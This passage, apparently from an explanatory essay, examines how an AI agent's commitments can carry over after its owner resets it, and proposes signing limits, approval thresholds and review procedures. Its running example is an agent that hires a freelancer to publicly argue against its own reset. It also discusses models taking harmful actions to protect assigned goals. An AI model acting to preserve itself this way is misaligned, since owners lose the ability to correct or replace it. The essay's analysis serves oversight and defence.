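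When asked, agents can also describe what they would pass on. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers asked agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to write to a future instance of themselves. One named its relationship with a particular user as worth carrying forward, and another set out a mission to help other agents see a problem. The researchers requested these notes, so the notes are poor evidence that agents would write them unasked.

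### People who bring a persona back

Some people try to get an AI system restored after its operator withdraws it, even when nobody owes them anything. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). But in early 2026 it announced that it would end developers' access to the model. The same paper mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

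Attachment was only one reason users objected to GPT-4o's retirement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a personal bond in 402 of them, about 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and found its successor less reliable for it. Users also complained about how the retirement was handled, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) treats notice periods, the pace of the retirement and the readiness of replacements as a separate theme.

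Other users rebuilt what they had lost. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, copied memory logs and custom instructions from ChatGPT to rival services, and many described the companion as encouraging the move. The copies varied in quality. One man in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) called his "a xerox of a Xerox". A user quoted in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese companion services, found that conversation still came naturally after the transfer.

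It is hard to establish whether anything planned this. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay based on one person's search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes users who save files defining a persona so that it can return, and who share guides to doing so. The essayist thinks the pattern most likely emerged without a plan. A commenter objects to the word "parasitic" and suggests that many of these users believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, which would explain their behavior.

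For the carry-over argument, the GPT-4o campaign is the best real example of a withdrawal causing enough trouble for an operator to reverse it. In the case of the transferred companions, outsiders used their own records to bring an old persona to a new system. Neither case involved a commercial commitment, though, and both depended on strong feelings. The freelancer, by contrast, has $200 a month at stake and may not care what the posts are about.

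### Does the argument need an agent that plans ahead?

One objection, supported by fair evidence, is that today's agents don't pursue aims over the months that a retainer lasts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks with lasting memory, email and a scheduler. The agents could have written themselves lists of steps toward a goal and worked through them unprompted, but they rarely or never did, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. Faulty scheduling may explain some of this, but the researchers didn't see agents plan and work this way after fixing the setup either. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), no agent tried to persist beyond the end of its session. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

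This is strong evidence against deliberate planning as the usual explanation. It is much weaker evidence against drift, which requires only that an agent act once on a misleading note. An agent can sign a twelve-month contract in a few minutes, and the freelancer and the bank then keep the arrangement going.

Low rates of bad behavior in tests also need some interpretation. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, study cases in which a model must either do harm or give up its goal. They split the rate of harmful action into two factors:

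P(harm) = P(resolves the conflict) × P(harm, given that it resolves it)

Resolving the conflict means either doing the harm or refusing and losing the goal. Suppose two models each do harm in 2% of runs. One resolves the conflict every time and refuses in 98% of runs. The other resolves it in only 4% of runs and does harm in half of those. The second model could become much more dangerous if it got better at working out what was going on. In the paper's simulated office tasks, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never resolved the conflict. The paper's tests covered only one model, Qwen2.5-32B, but the same caution applies to an agent that has never hired anyone to oppose a reset, because it may never have worked out that a reset was coming.

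A second objection is that most commitments are harmless. In the shop, five of the six would make sense under any agent, or with no agent at all. The argument needs only one harmful commitment, but the proportion matters for what an owner should do. If the owner cancelled all six to stop the agent's purpose, the roaster would lose a customer and the worker would lose a summer of Saturday work, though neither had anything to do with that purpose. The freelancer may be just as innocent, and has a claim to payment that doesn't depend on why the agent offered the work.

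Operators can also terminate most arrangements. For a small shop, this probably keeps the danger modest once the owner has found the contract. Finding it is harder than ending it, because a payment for a campaign to keep the agent looks like ordinary marketing on a bank statement. Termination also can't undo the effect of posts that people have already read.

### Limits on what an agent can sign

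An owner can prevent much of the problem by limiting the commitments an agent may make on its own. The table applies three possible limits to the retainer.

| Limit | Effect on the retainer | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment longer than three months | One payment of $200 is left on 1 June | The agent can't secure the cup price for six months |
| Human approval above $500 in total | The owner sees the $2,400 contract before the agent signs it | The owner's time, and slower deals |
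| One month's notice in every continuing contract | The shop can leave for $200 on 1 June | Counterparties may charge more |

A limit on value has to apply to the whole contract. A $500 limit on single payments would allow the $200-a-month retainer. The limit should also apply to the combined value of separate deals with the same counterparty. Otherwise, an agent could stay under it by signing twelve monthly contracts instead of one for the year.

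Approval works only if the owner reads what the agent wants to sign. The agents in Anthropic's week-long market made 186 deals, and at two minutes each, one person would have needed more than six hours to check them. An owner facing that many requests would soon approve them without looking. It makes more sense for the agent to ask for approval only when a deal is long-term, large or unusual, or concerns the agent's own position, such as a deal to pay for its upkeep or praise it in public.

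Whether a notice clause is worth its price depends on how likely the owner is to use it. Suppose the freelancer would have charged $220 a month instead of $200 for a contract the shop could leave early. Over a full year, that adds $240. If the owner gave notice on 1 June, the shop would pay for three months, $660 instead of $2,400, and save $1,740. The clause saves money on average if the chance of giving notice then is above about 12%, since 240 ÷ (1,740 + 240) ≈ 0.12. That seems a good bargain for an experimental agent that the owner expects to reset often, but it may not be for a coffee supplier the shop has used for years.

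Software can enforce such limits without relying on the agent to remember them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to each action a proof that the action follows the agreed rules. A separate program called the Airlock checks the proof. If the proof fails, the Airlock blocks the action and returns the reason, and the agent can try again. The rules hold even if someone has hijacked the agent. In a hotel-booking example, they include an approved list, the permitted nights and a running total of what the agent has committed to spend.

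The Airlock could have blocked a retainer that was too long or too expensive. It would have let through a short contract with an approved writer, whatever the posts were for, because a purpose is hard to state as a rule that a program can check. The Airlock also keeps a contract running between the agent's actions and makes sure the contract ends as agreed. This would help the roaster after a reset, but it would also preserve a badly chosen contract.

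### Review before the fresh agent inherits anything

Because limits can't catch every bad purpose, the owner should review the recovered commitments before giving any to the fresh agent. A useful test is to ask what each commitment would still achieve if a person took over the agent's job. The coffee order would still bring coffee, and the Saturday shifts would still staff the shop, but posts in favor of keeping the agent would achieve very little. The test can also flag harmless commitments, such as a support contract for the agent's software, so the owner should look more closely at any that fail instead of canceling them automatically.

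Better records would make the review faster. Ding and colleagues propose linking each commitment to the internal record that justified it. An owner who found the note about good press could then go straight to the deals based on it, instead of having to guess each deal's purpose from its terms. Keeping the links means keeping some of the old agent's notes, which the owner should store where the fresh agent can't read them.

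Some designs for long-lived agents already control what a successor receives. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe a procedure for moving an agent to a new model or server. The old copy stops and loses its authority before the new one starts. Commitments and unfinished work enter lasting memory only under explicit rules, and people decide whether the successor may run. But the procedure is meant to preserve the agent, so its checks detect lost or altered data. An aim that should not carry over would pass them if it had been properly recorded.

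A companion paper, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), treats "mission and durable commitments" as one component of an agent's identity. That makes sense when the owner wants the agent to stay the same. An owner who has reset an agent to change its aims needs to separate the two, passing on the shop's debts but not the old mission.

For the retainer, the owner's private ledger could record what the posts were meant to do. If the owner has given a month's notice, the fresh agent's copy needs only "Freelancer: $200 due in June, then ends. Send questions about the posts to the owner." Its general instructions could add that the agent should check the ledger when a message cites an earlier agreement, and that the message alone doesn't justify taking up a project the ledger doesn't list. The warning that worked in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments was about as short, though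 nobody has tested one against a polite request from a supplier. An agent with these instructions will ask the owner more questions, including some about ordinary orders.
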